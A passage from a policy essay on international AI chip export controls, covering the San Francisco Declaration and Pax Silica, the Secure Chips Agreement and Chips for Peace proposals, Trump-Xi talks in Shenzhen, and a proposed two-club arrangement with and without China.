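The signatories did not agree on a list of chips, a performance limit or the countries they regard as hostile. No signatory has to require a licence, refuse a buyer, report a refusal or avoid undercutting other signatories. There is no voting rule and no penalty. The five working groups could draft such rules, but none deals specifically with export licences.

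Only three of the five governments that a chip club most needs signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Netherlands did not, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica by June. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its absence from the signatories is awkward but probably deliberate, since many governments avoid signing agreements with Taiwan for fear of offending China.

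American officials have also presented Pax Silica as a way to get more technology. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, told participants in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But the same month, The National reports, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models. In November, one day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States announced that it would require a licence for AI chips going there. Four days later President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

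Each decision may have had a reason, but together they make the benefits of membership look unreliable. Cytera, in *Pax Silica*, quotes a policy researcher who sums up the arrangement as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." He argues that the group needs clear entry criteria and clear responsibilities for partners. A chip club should also promise its members a notice period before any member restricts supplies to another.

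### Exchanging chips for safety rules

Two proposals from 2024 would make access to chips depend on how a country regulates AI, rather than mainly on whether it is an ally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. A new international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry of individually numbered chips, then add records of who holds them, random audits and security features in the hardware.

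Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. It proposes a club of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with one another, and keep chips from countries that would undermine these rules. The United States and its allies would start the club, using their position in the chip supply chain.

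| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a country must do | Have an international agency certify its AI rules | Regulate frontier AI and help restrict supplies to others | Nothing specific |
| What it gets | Permission to import advanced chips | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | A place in working groups |
| Who decides | A new international agency | The members, led at first by the United States and its allies | Each government |
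| China's position | Could qualify by meeting the standard | Outside at first, could join later | Outside |

Either proposal would give chip controls an agreed purpose, as the NPT does for nuclear exports. The Secure Chips Agreement is fairer to outsiders, because it would give them a published standard to meet. But it would take longer, and Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades. He also assumes that the capability of frontier models will keep depending on large amounts of compute, and says the case for the agreement would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, which they already have.

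Both proposals require the leading supplier to accept the rules itself. Trump has long argued that regulating AI would help China win, so the United States might not qualify for a club that demanded strict domestic regulation. The NPT solved a similar problem by exempting the five existing nuclear powers from most inspections, and other countries have complained about the exemption ever since.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

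Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of their content or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

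Trump and Xi did not settle the dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main disagreements. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Trump wanted to sell China only older chips and said he would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

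An earlier agreement shows how slowly such promises turn into procedures. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They had also discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but VOA reported that it was still not working just before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

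Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage AI's risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. That seems fair. China has less reason than the United States to accept such an arrangement, and any joint rules would have to offer it more than a permanent second place in the technology.

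### Each rule with China outside and inside

A club that includes China could control sales to third countries but could hardly control sales to China. The table shows how this difference affects each rule.

| Rule | China outside | China inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting refusals | Works, and members can also share refusals of Chinese buyers | Works for buyers both sides distrust; members would withhold the rest |
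| No undercutting | Works for machines and memory; China can still sell its own chips | Needs an agreed list of buyers, or China could report refusing Taiwan and expect others to consult it |
| Restricting trade with outsiders | Works on countries without a chip industry; China can retaliate with minerals | Stronger, because outsiders would have almost nowhere else to buy |
| A fund | Can win over small buyers but not China | Works, though members would argue over whether China should pay or receive |
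| Extra time for poorer countries | Creates places to divert chips | Creates the same problem |
| Consensus | Slow but possible with a few suppliers | Gives China a veto over limits on itself |
| Majority voting | Works if the main suppliers accept it | Neither China nor the United States would let others outvote it on its own security |
| Foreign direct product rule | Strong against allied factories, weak against Chinese ones | China would demand an end to it or use its own version |

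The best arrangement is therefore two clubs. The five main supplier governments should form one, without China, to control chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory. They already have most of the necessary laws, and a no-undercut rule would address their main fear, that a competitor will take the sales they give up. They should not add ordinary electronics to the list, because they would lose more trade and the allies who care least about competing with China.

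A wider group that included China could try to keep chips from buyers that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to arm, such as terrorist groups and criminal hackers. It could begin with a shared list of such buyers and a working channel for discussing incidents. North Korea would be a harder case, since China protects it from some sanctions. The group's role would be modest at first, but would matter more if Huawei began to export chips in large numbers.

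The Soviet Union belonged to the NSG for more than a decade while CoCom was refusing it computers and machine tools. China has been in the NSG since 2004, and when the United States tightened controls on nuclear exports to China in 2018, neither country left the group. The two chip clubs should have separate meetings and staff, so that a dispute over the H200 does not stop officials from warning each other about a buyer that worries both sides.
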